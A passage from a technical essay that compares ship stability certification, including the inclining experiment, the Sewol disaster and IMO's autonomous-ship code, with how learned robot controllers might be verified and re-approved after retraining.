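More varied training helps if the designer knows what to vary. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a similar maze game, the policy kept heading for a corner until training had placed the reward across a fairly large area around that corner. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) instead has the policy learn several hypotheses about the reward that all fit the training data. Both methods work better when the designer suspects which features might be confused.

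A naval architect can fairly object that stability rules are only meant to prevent capsizing, and that navigation has its own rules. Engineers can likewise certify the boat's stability and then check separately where it comes to rest when they move, recolour or remove the buoy. The boat's position is a pair of numbers, so they can see at once whether it is in the wrong place.

### When the instruction decides what counts as failure

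For a robot that follows instructions, the wrong place may not be visible in the state at all. Zhou and colleagues define success by a function

$$G(s, l) \in \{0, 1\},$$

where $s$ is the state of the scene and $l$ is the instruction. A can of soup in the basket is a success if the instruction asked for soup and a failure if it asked for tomato sauce. The calculation of a safe set, by contrast, starts with a function of the physical state alone, such as the angle left before the rod is horizontal.

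To calculate a separate safe set for each instruction, an engineer would have to define the states to avoid. "Not successful" can't be the definition, because every run begins with the task unfinished and the robot would start in the forbidden region. The engineer would have to specify the harmful states for each instruction, such as a broken jar or a knife pointing at someone, and nobody can do this for every sentence a customer might speak.

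Tests of robot models show that the problem occurs in practice. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell to almost zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the target object, the arm grasped at the empty space where the object usually stood.

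Many of these errors may have a simpler cause than goal misgeneralisation, which they resemble. Langosco and colleagues argue that a policy needs varied training to acquire robust abilities, and that without it, training tends to produce memorised sequences of actions. An arm that closes on empty air is probably replaying a memorised movement. The two kinds of error need different remedies, because better vision would help an arm that cannot find the soup but not one that easily finds the soup when asked for something else.

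A policy that ignores what an instruction means can still be sensitive to how it is worded. OpenVLA-OFT needed no instruction for some of Fei and colleagues' tasks, yet a single irrelevant clause disabled it and one other model in Chen and colleagues' tests. A model could therefore pass a test with reworded instructions for the wrong reason, and a test that checks only for wrong movements would miss its sensitivity to wording.

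Ships have a milder version of this difficulty, because a ship can fail without capsizing, as the *Maersk Essen* did when it lost containers. But once regulators decide which angle of roll counts as a failure, anyone can measure whether a ship has reached it. Measurements of a delivery can't show whether it was correct unless we also know what somebody asked for.

### Behaviour that changes after certification

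Retraining can change a policy's recovery more than any refit changes a hull. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy that had copied one demonstration succeeded in 10% of trials on three tasks when the objects stood 5 centimetres from their usual positions, and in 64% after reinforcement learning. The improvement did not carry over to every kind of change. When the task was to place a book in a holder, reinforcement learning raised success from 37% to 99% with the original book, but only from 0% to 2% with a different kind of object. A developer who saw only the first of these results might expect the policy to be more robust in general.

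A policy that keeps learning during operation can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose an online learner saves energy by reducing policy A's gain by 2% after every calm day. The gain starts at 15 N·m/rad, and the rod needs at least 10 N·m/rad to stay upright.

| Calm days | Gain | Net restoring slope | Recoverable energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 N·m/rad | 5.0 N·m/rad | 0.94 J |
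| 10 | 12.3 N·m/rad | 2.3 N·m/rad | 0.57 J |
| 21 | 9.8 N·m/rad | −0.2 N·m/rad | none |

The rod stands upright for the first 20 days, so the operating record looks perfect. Testing the largest tilt from which the policy can recover would not reveal the change either, because the motor's limit sets that angle, which is still 44.4° on the tenth day. A test with knocks would reveal the change, as would a rule that limits how far the learner may move the gain from its certified value.

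Even a frozen policy meets conditions that change while it works. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated task twice, with the same actions until the arm came near an object. In the second run, they then made one change, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or inserting an obstacle. Across 14 models, success rates fell by 11 to 26 percentage points. Between 21% and 56% of the runs that had succeeded without the change failed with it.

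Part of the difficulty is that many of these models choose several actions at once and carry them all out before taking a new observation, so the arm can keep reaching for a place the object has left. Zhang and colleagues had the model choose new actions more often, which changed the results but did not remove the loss at any setting they tried. The arm's earlier movements had also brought it to a position from which the changed task might be harder than from the starting position. A success rate measured with the new conditions in place from the start may therefore overestimate how often the model succeeds when conditions change mid-task.

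Ships also change as they burn fuel and load cargo, but these changes affect the righting arm mainly through draught and the height of the centre of gravity (KG), which the officers can calculate before each voyage. Retraining a controller can alter every weight in its network, and no small set of those weights has a role equivalent to KG.

Engineers could remeasure a few margins of a physical controller, such as the delay margin, after each retraining. Image-driven policies have no such short list of margins, so the nearest equivalent is to repeat a broad set of tests. Chen and colleagues' set takes 13,200 disturbed runs for each model, which is practical after every update in a simulator but hardly on a real robot.

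### The hull and the helmsman

Much of this criticism compares the learned policy with the hull, which may be the wrong match. A ship's righting-arm curve describes what the ship's shape and weight can withstand, regardless of who is steering, and a bad helmsman can still take a good ship into a dangerous sea. For a controlled machine, the better counterpart to this curve is the safe set, which does not depend on the policy either. The policy is closer to the helmsman, because it determines how much of the available safety the machine uses.

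The relation between the two is simple to state. Let $S$ be the safe set and $S_\pi$ the set of states from which a particular policy $\pi$ keeps the machine safe against the same disturbances. Then

$$S_\pi \subseteq S$$

for every policy, because $S$ already assumes the best possible control. Retraining, a notch in the policy or a drifting gain can change only $S_\pi$.

This reply answers much of the objection about change. An engineer can calculate the safe set once for a given machine and use it until the motor wears, the load changes or the weather exceeds the assumed bound. Engineers know how to measure all of these changes, which resemble those that ships' officers already deal with.

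But the match is weak in one respect: a hull rights a ship without any action from the crew, whereas being in a safe set means only that some control action would keep the machine safe. Let $S_0$ be the set of states from which a machine stays safe with its controls switched off. This set is large for a ship in moderate weather. For a wheeled warehouse robot with brakes that close when the power fails, it includes every state with enough room to stop. It is effectively empty for the pendulum and for a drone in flight.

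| Machine | With the controls off | What a bad policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Rights itself from moderate heel | Steer it into a dangerous sea or turn too sharply |
| Wheeled robot with automatic brakes | Stops | Drive it too fast to stop in time |
| Inverted pendulum | Falls | Drop it from any state |
| Drone in flight | Falls | Drop it from any state |

The comparison with a helmsman is therefore accurate for the ship and the wheeled robot, but too generous for the other two. For those, engineers have to add the protection that a hull gives a ship. Runtime assurance does this in effect, but only in states from which the backup controller can recover. Designers who have the choice could also prefer machines that come to rest safely without control, because a controller's flaws matter less when the machine depends less on it to stay upright.

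Treating the policy as a helmsman also raises the question of how to examine it. Maritime authorities license officers based on training and examinations, and examiners have long experience of how people go wrong. A person who can steer a ship can usually still do so after a minor change in what they see. Tests like *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-MOR* begin to provide a comparable examination for robot policies, but the results so far give little reason to trust a policy in conditions that the test did not include. For example, a policy that passes with one camera angle may fail when the angle changes by 13°.

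For robots that act on images, engineers can still limit some hazards by treating the machine separately from its controller, like a hull and its helmsman. A robot arm's body, motors and brakes have limits that do not depend on the network. An engineer can cap the arm's speed and force so that it cannot injure anyone it touches, and can prove that the cap holds whatever the camera shows. Keeping the arm away from people is harder, because the safety monitor may depend on the same images as the network.

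Physical limits on a robot's motion do not cover harm that depends on the meaning of an instruction. A hospital robot can place the wrong medicine on a tray while staying within its speed and force limits and well inside any safe set calculated from its joints. To catch the error, a monitor would have to read the label and compare it with the prescription.

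## Approval, and re-approval after a change

Ships change over time, though more slowly than a policy in training. Owners add cabins and cranes, and even new paint adds weight. Governments approve a ship's stability from calculated curves and a measurement of the finished ship, and they require further checks once changes pass set limits. Each of these steps has a possible counterpart for a learned controller.

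### The inclining experiment

Naval architects know a hull's shape precisely from its plans. They know the height of the centre of gravity less well, because it depends on thousands of separate parts, from engines to cables. The inclining experiment measures that height. The crew moves a known weight $w$ a distance $d$ across the deck, and the ship, of total weight $W$, heels to the angle $\varphi$ at which its righting moment balances the shift. Hence

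$$GM = \frac{w\,d}{W\tan\varphi}.$$

Suppose the barge from the earlier sections weighs 600 tonnes when empty and floats at a draught of 1.5 metres, where its metacentre is 6.31 m above the keel. The crew moves 5 tonnes 8 metres to one side, and the end of a 6-metre pendulum hung inside the hull swings 150 millimetres, so $\tan\varphi$ is 0.025. The metacentric height is then 40/15, or 2.67 m, which puts the centre of gravity 3.64 m above the keel. If the designer had calculated 3.50 m, the pendulum should have swung only 143 millimetres, and the extra 7 millimetres would show that the calculated height was 14 centimetres too low.

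Such small readings need care, and an annex to IMO's 2008 code gives detailed instructions for the test. A standard test uses eight weight movements. When the naval architect plots the moment against the tangent of the heel, the results should lie on a straight line. Water moving in a tank would make the barge heel further and its centre of gravity seem higher than it is. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency therefore wants loose water removed and as few tanks as possible with liquid in them.

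### An equivalent test for a controller

A certificate for a learned controller relies on a model of the machine, with estimates of its mass, motor strength and delay. An engineer can copy the inclining experiment almost exactly on the example pendulum. While policy A holds the rod up, a steady torque of 0.25 N·m should tilt it by 2.9° if the net restoring slope is 5 N·m/rad. If it tilts by 4.1° instead, the slope is only 3.5 N·m/rad.

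The result does not identify the cause, which might be a mass of 1.15 kg instead of 1 kg or a motor that delivers only 90% of the commanded torque. Either fault would reduce the recoverable energy from 0.94 J to just under 0.6 J and make the certificate wrong, but the repairs are different. The ship's test is easier to interpret because the plans give the hull's shape and the draught marks give its weight, which leaves one unknown.

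A steady push also doesn't show how much delay the machine has. To measure that, the engineer can add delay to the loop until the rod starts to oscillate. Policy A becomes unstable at a total delay of 33 milliseconds, so if the rod starts to oscillate with 5 milliseconds added, the machine already had about 28.

Both tests cover only small tilts. An inclining experiment also heels the ship by only a few degrees, but naval architects can calculate the rest of the righting-arm curve from the hull's shape. Engineers can do much the same for a small network that reads a tilt angle, but not for a policy that acts on camera images.

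### When a change requires a new test

After a ship enters service, its owner must total the weight of everything added, removed or moved since the last inclining experiment. IMO's *Unified Interpretation of SOLAS Chapter II-1* (2022) gives the limits for the empty ship, shown in the table below. The largest change determines what is required.

| Change in weight | Change in height of centre of gravity | Lengthwise shift of centre of gravity | What the owner must do |
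|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% | Up to 0.5% of the ship's length | Keep a record |
| 1 to 2% | 0.5 to 1% | 0.5 to 1% of length | Give the master new stability information, based on calculation |
| Over 2% | Over 1% | Over 1% of length | Repeat the inclining experiment |

Suppose the barge's owner adds a 3-tonne cabin with its centre 10 metres above the keel. The barge's weight increases by 0.5% and its centre of gravity rises by 0.9%, so a calculation is enough. A second identical cabin brings the total rise to 1.7%, and the barge needs a new experiment. If the rule assessed each change separately, the owner could keep adding cabins without ever needing an experiment. Lloyd's Register, a classification society (a body that inspects and certifies ships), notes that the record of alterations must stay on board with the stability booklet.

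Passenger ships also need a lightweight survey at least every five years. It checks the ship's weight and how far along the ship the centre of gravity is, but not how high it is. If the barge's owner moved 5 tonnes of equipment straight up from 1 metre above the keel to 10 metres, the centre of gravity would rise by 2%, twice the limit. The survey would not detect this, and the change would show up only in an honest record of alterations.

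A checksum has a similar weakness as a routine check on a learned controller, because it confirms only that the network's file is unchanged, and the closed loop can change even when the file does not. If policy A runs with a delay of 20 milliseconds and a new camera driver adds 15, the loop becomes unstable although the network's weights are unchanged. A certificate should therefore list the computer, drivers, sensors, motors and permitted payload, and become void if any changes beyond a stated limit.

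The percentage of a network's weights that has changed is a poor measure of a modification, because the output can change completely when only a few weights are altered, or hardly at all when many are. The change in a measured margin is more informative, and it should be counted from the last approved version, as in the naval rule. The online learner in the earlier example reduced policy A's gain by 2% after every calm day. A cumulative limit of 5% would have required a new test on the third day, when the net slope was still 4.1 N·m/rad. A limit of 5% per step would never have required a test, and the rod would have fallen.

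### The *Sewol*

Re-approval protects people only if the operator keeps to the new limits. The South Korean ferry *Sewol* capsized on 16 April 2014, killing 304 of the 476 people on board. Its owner had bought the ship second-hand from Japan and added passenger cabins high in the stern, which raised the centre of gravity by about half a metre. The Korean Register, a classification society, approved the altered ship on condition that it carry more ballast and no more than about 1,000 tonnes of cargo, far less than before, but the operator ignored these limits.

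On its last voyage the ship carried more than 2,100 tonnes of cargo and less than half the required ballast. The missing ballast offset most of the extra cargo's weight, so the draught marks gave little warning. During a sharp turn to starboard the ship heeled to port, badly secured cargo slid to the low side, and the ship could not recover. Investigators disagreed for years about whether the helmsman or a steering fault caused the turn.

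The Associated Press reported in 2014 that the ferry had exceeded its cargo limit on 246 voyages in the previous 13 months, nearly every voyage for which it had declared any cargo. Neither the coast guard nor the shipping association that oversaw departures had known about the new limit. By the rule of three, 246 voyages without a capsize show only that the risk was below about 1.2% per voyage, and a risk that high would be unacceptable for a ferry. Even so, those voyages may have made overloading seem safe.

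The re-approval had identified the danger and set a limit that would have reduced it. If a change lowers a robot's permitted payload, its operator could make the same mistake and keep loading it as before because nothing has gone wrong yet. The robot could weigh each load with the force sensors in its arm, refuse any above the limit, and report each refusal to someone outside the company that profits from heavier loads.

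### Sister ships and identical copies

A new ship can sometimes use the results of a sister ship's inclining experiment. IMO's *Unified Interpretation of SOLAS Chapter II-1* (2005) defines a sister ship as one built by the same yard from the same plans. The yard calculates the new ship's weight from its draughts and compares it with the lead ship's weight. The weights may differ by at most 2% for ships up to 50 metres long and 1% for ships of 160 metres or more, with intermediate limits for lengths in between. The lengthwise centre of gravity may differ by at most 0.5% of the length. Within these limits, the designers use the lead ship's centre-of-gravity height or their own calculated figure for the new ship, whichever is higher. The current SOLAS convention allows this only for cargo ships.

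Weighing two ships built to the same plans can reveal differences in their construction, but not a mistake in the plans. The *Diana II* and the *Estonia* had identical bows, and weighing either ship would not have revealed that the bow locks were too weak.

Copies of a learned policy are more alike than any two ships because every number in the network is the same, so a proof about the network's output holds for every copy and need not be repeated. The machines that run the policy do vary. Suppose a factory builds 500 pendulums whose delays average 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 4. A typical one is stable under policy A, but about 11 of the 500 have delays above 33 milliseconds and are not. One approval can cover the software, but every machine needs its own quick test, and it is sensible to copy the naval practice of using the less favourable figure.

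Shared flaws also change the pattern of accidents. If each of 500 robots independently has a 1-in-500 chance of a serious accident each year, the fleet has about one a year. If a shared flaw instead disables all of them on the same day once every 500 years, the average is the same, but 500 accidents happen at once. Remote supervision makes this worse, because one person may be watching several machines that all need help at the same time. But when a flaw is found in one copy, the operator knows that every copy has it and can stop the whole fleet after the first accident. Regulators could therefore accept a shared approval on condition that somebody can stop the fleet quickly.

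### Re-verifying a retrained network

A retrained policy has no operating record of its own, but part of a mathematical proof for the old policy can be reused. The simplest way to save work is to keep the old Lyapunov function and check whether it still decreases under the new policy, instead of finding a new one. The check can still be slow, and took Li and colleagues 21 hours for a cart and pole.

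Shubham Ugare and colleagues shortened this kind of check in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023). Their branch-and-bound program records which ways of splitting the problem were useful for the old network and starts from those for the new one. For small changes, such as rounding the weights, this made verification 3.8 times faster on average for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. A similar speedup would cut 21 hours to about five and a half, but they tested the networks alone, not in a closed loop with a machine.

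Another method reuses part of an earlier safety proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan, 2021) considers a proof that sets a range for the output of a middle layer and shows that every value in that range leads to a safe final output. If retraining changes only the layers before that point, an engineer needs to show only that their output still falls within the old range, because the rest of the proof still holds.

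Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang bound the difference between two networks directly in *ReluDiff* (2020). Suppose retraining reduces policy A's gain by 1%, from 15 to 14.85 N·m/rad. For tilts between 0.2 and 0.4 radians, the old torque lies between 3 and 6 N·m and the new torque between 2.97 and 5.94 N·m. These two ranges alone allow a difference of up to 3.03 N·m. Analyzing both networks together would show that the difference is 0.15 times the tilt, so it is at most 0.06 N·m.

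An engineer could use that figure to decide whether an old certificate still applies. The new policy behaves like the old one plus a disturbance no larger than the difference between them. Under policy A, a rod that starts upright stays up against any disturbance of up to about 0.48 N·m. A retrained policy that differs from A by at most 0.3 N·m at every tilt and speed therefore can't drop the rod from that start, though the rod may settle up to 3.4° from upright. Wind counts against the same 0.48 N·m, so allowing 0.3 N·m for retraining leaves about 0.18 N·m for wind.

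These methods work best when little has changed, but developers usually retrain a policy because they want it to behave differently. Reinforcement learning that greatly raises a robot's success rate must change many of its actions. The engineer can then reuse old results only where the behaviour is the same, and must prove the new behaviour everywhere else. None of the three methods extends easily to policies that act on images, because engineers rarely have a proof for the first version.

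### The code for autonomous ships

IMO now has to apply its approval process to software as well as hulls. On 21 May 2026 it adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which took effect on 1 July. The code will remain voluntary for at least two years, according to IMO (2026). The U.S. Coast Guard notes that it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, whether they steer themselves or people steer them from shore. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, on board or not.

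The annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) contain the full text. Several of its definitions resemble concepts from control theory. The table applies these definitions to an invented ship that detects other vessels with a camera network and radar.

| Term | Meaning in the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational envelope | The capabilities and limits of the whole ship | Wind up to 15 m/s, on one coastal route |
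| Operational design domain | The range in which one system works as intended | The camera network needs visibility of two nautical miles |
| Degraded state | A system has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | In fog, the ship slows down and relies on radar |
| Fallback state | A state planned in advance, for when the ship cannot stay within its envelope | The radar fails too, and the ship stops and holds its position |
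| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state | The ship sails on without camera or radar |

If the ship cannot hold its position either, a contingency plan applies, such as dropping an anchor. The fallback state does the same job as the backup controller in runtime assurance, and it must likewise begin early enough to work. If the envelope extended right up to the point where a fallback could no longer save the ship, there would be no time to react. IMO requires designers to show that each fallback state works, but does not specify how much margin they must leave before that point.

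The chapters on system design and software set general principles. Systems must keep working when a component fails, and all software needs a well-defined design domain and tests throughout its life. Its decisions must be explainable, and a person must be able to override it in time. Some of these principles are hard for learned software to meet, but IMO sets no separate requirements for it. For example, IMO does not specify how complete an explanation of a neural network's decision must be. Systems must also be able to adapt to new surroundings, while software must behave consistently, so a policy that adapts by continuing to learn at sea may violate the consistency requirement.

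The chapter on stability requires an autonomous ship to meet the 2008 code, which sets minimum values for metacentric height and righting-arm areas, like any other ship. The ship also needs a stability control system that continuously checks its loading and motions, raises an alarm when they leave the envelope, and suggests remedies such as a new course. The system must not depend on any single part, and a person or an independent program must be able to supervise it. Such a system might have detected the overloading of the *Sewol* if it had measured the loads instead of relying on figures entered by the crew.

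The same code therefore sets numerical minimums for the hull but none for the software that steers it. The record attached to the certificate has blanks for the ship's environmental, geographical and operational limits. IMO's guidance on filling them in gives "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" as an example of a traffic limit. The designer proposes the numbers, and the government whose flag the ship flies decides whether they provide the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

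Approval runs from a preliminary design through testing to a final certificate. Simulation can supply part of the evidence but cannot replace full-scale tests, so IMO requires a trial of the finished product, just as it requires the inclining experiment. A provisional certificate lets a ship operate during these tests, within a stated area and period. Every autonomous ship needs its own complete initial survey, and the survey rules do not provide a shorter one for sister ships.

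After a major modification the ship needs an additional survey. IMO's examples include software updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of any software system, where "stability" means reliable running, not resistance to capsizing. There is no threshold like the 2% limit on a ship's weight, so it is unclear whether a small weekly retraining would count as a major modification. After any software change, the owner must also review the document that describes how the ship operates, and must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if that description changes. A retrained policy could steer quite differently even if the description stays the same. In that case the additional survey would be the main safeguard, and the flag state would have to decide whether to require one.

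According to its *New international framework will regulate ships*, IMO plans to begin developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The main text of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force.

In the meantime, governments are to report their experience with the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time in May to plan how, and left the task to its next meeting, scheduled for 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Its draft instructions for that meeting include a reporting template and a shared database. If the data fields include measurements such as control delay or the distance kept from other ships, for safe voyages as well as accidents, IMO could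 look for minimum values as it did for righting arms in the 1960s.

### Aviation and road rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, and in November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications. Under the 2024 guidance, a developer must define the design domain, show that the training data cover it, and test how much small changes in input alter the trained model's output. The developer must also estimate how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the training data. EASA lets each project set the acceptable values. The guidance covers models that stay frozen after approval and does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

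Aviation sets numerical limits for whole systems. On a large airliner, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A developer cannot measure this failure rate on a new network the way a shipyard measures metacentric height.

The UN rules for cars come closer to the naval method. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. At 60 km/h, such a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, in seconds, exceeds

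$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². For a vehicle travelling 20 km/h slower, the limit is 0.81 seconds, a gap of about 4.5 metres.

Like the naval weather criterion, this rule prescribes a severe situation and requires the vehicle to survive it, whether engineers wrote the software by hand or trained it. Regulators can write such a rule because the situation is narrow enough to describe with a speed and a distance. The UN's vehicle regulators planned to vote in June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving. That regulation relies mainly on the manufacturer's documented safety argument, audits and monitoring of cars in use.

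Cars rely far more than ships do on shared approval, in which an authority tests a few examples of a model and the approval covers every copy the factory makes. A separate rule, Regulation 156, requires the manufacturer to assess whether each software update affects anything the authority approved, and to apply for an extension if it does. An inspector can read the lane-keeping software's identification number from the car to check whether the car is running an approved version.
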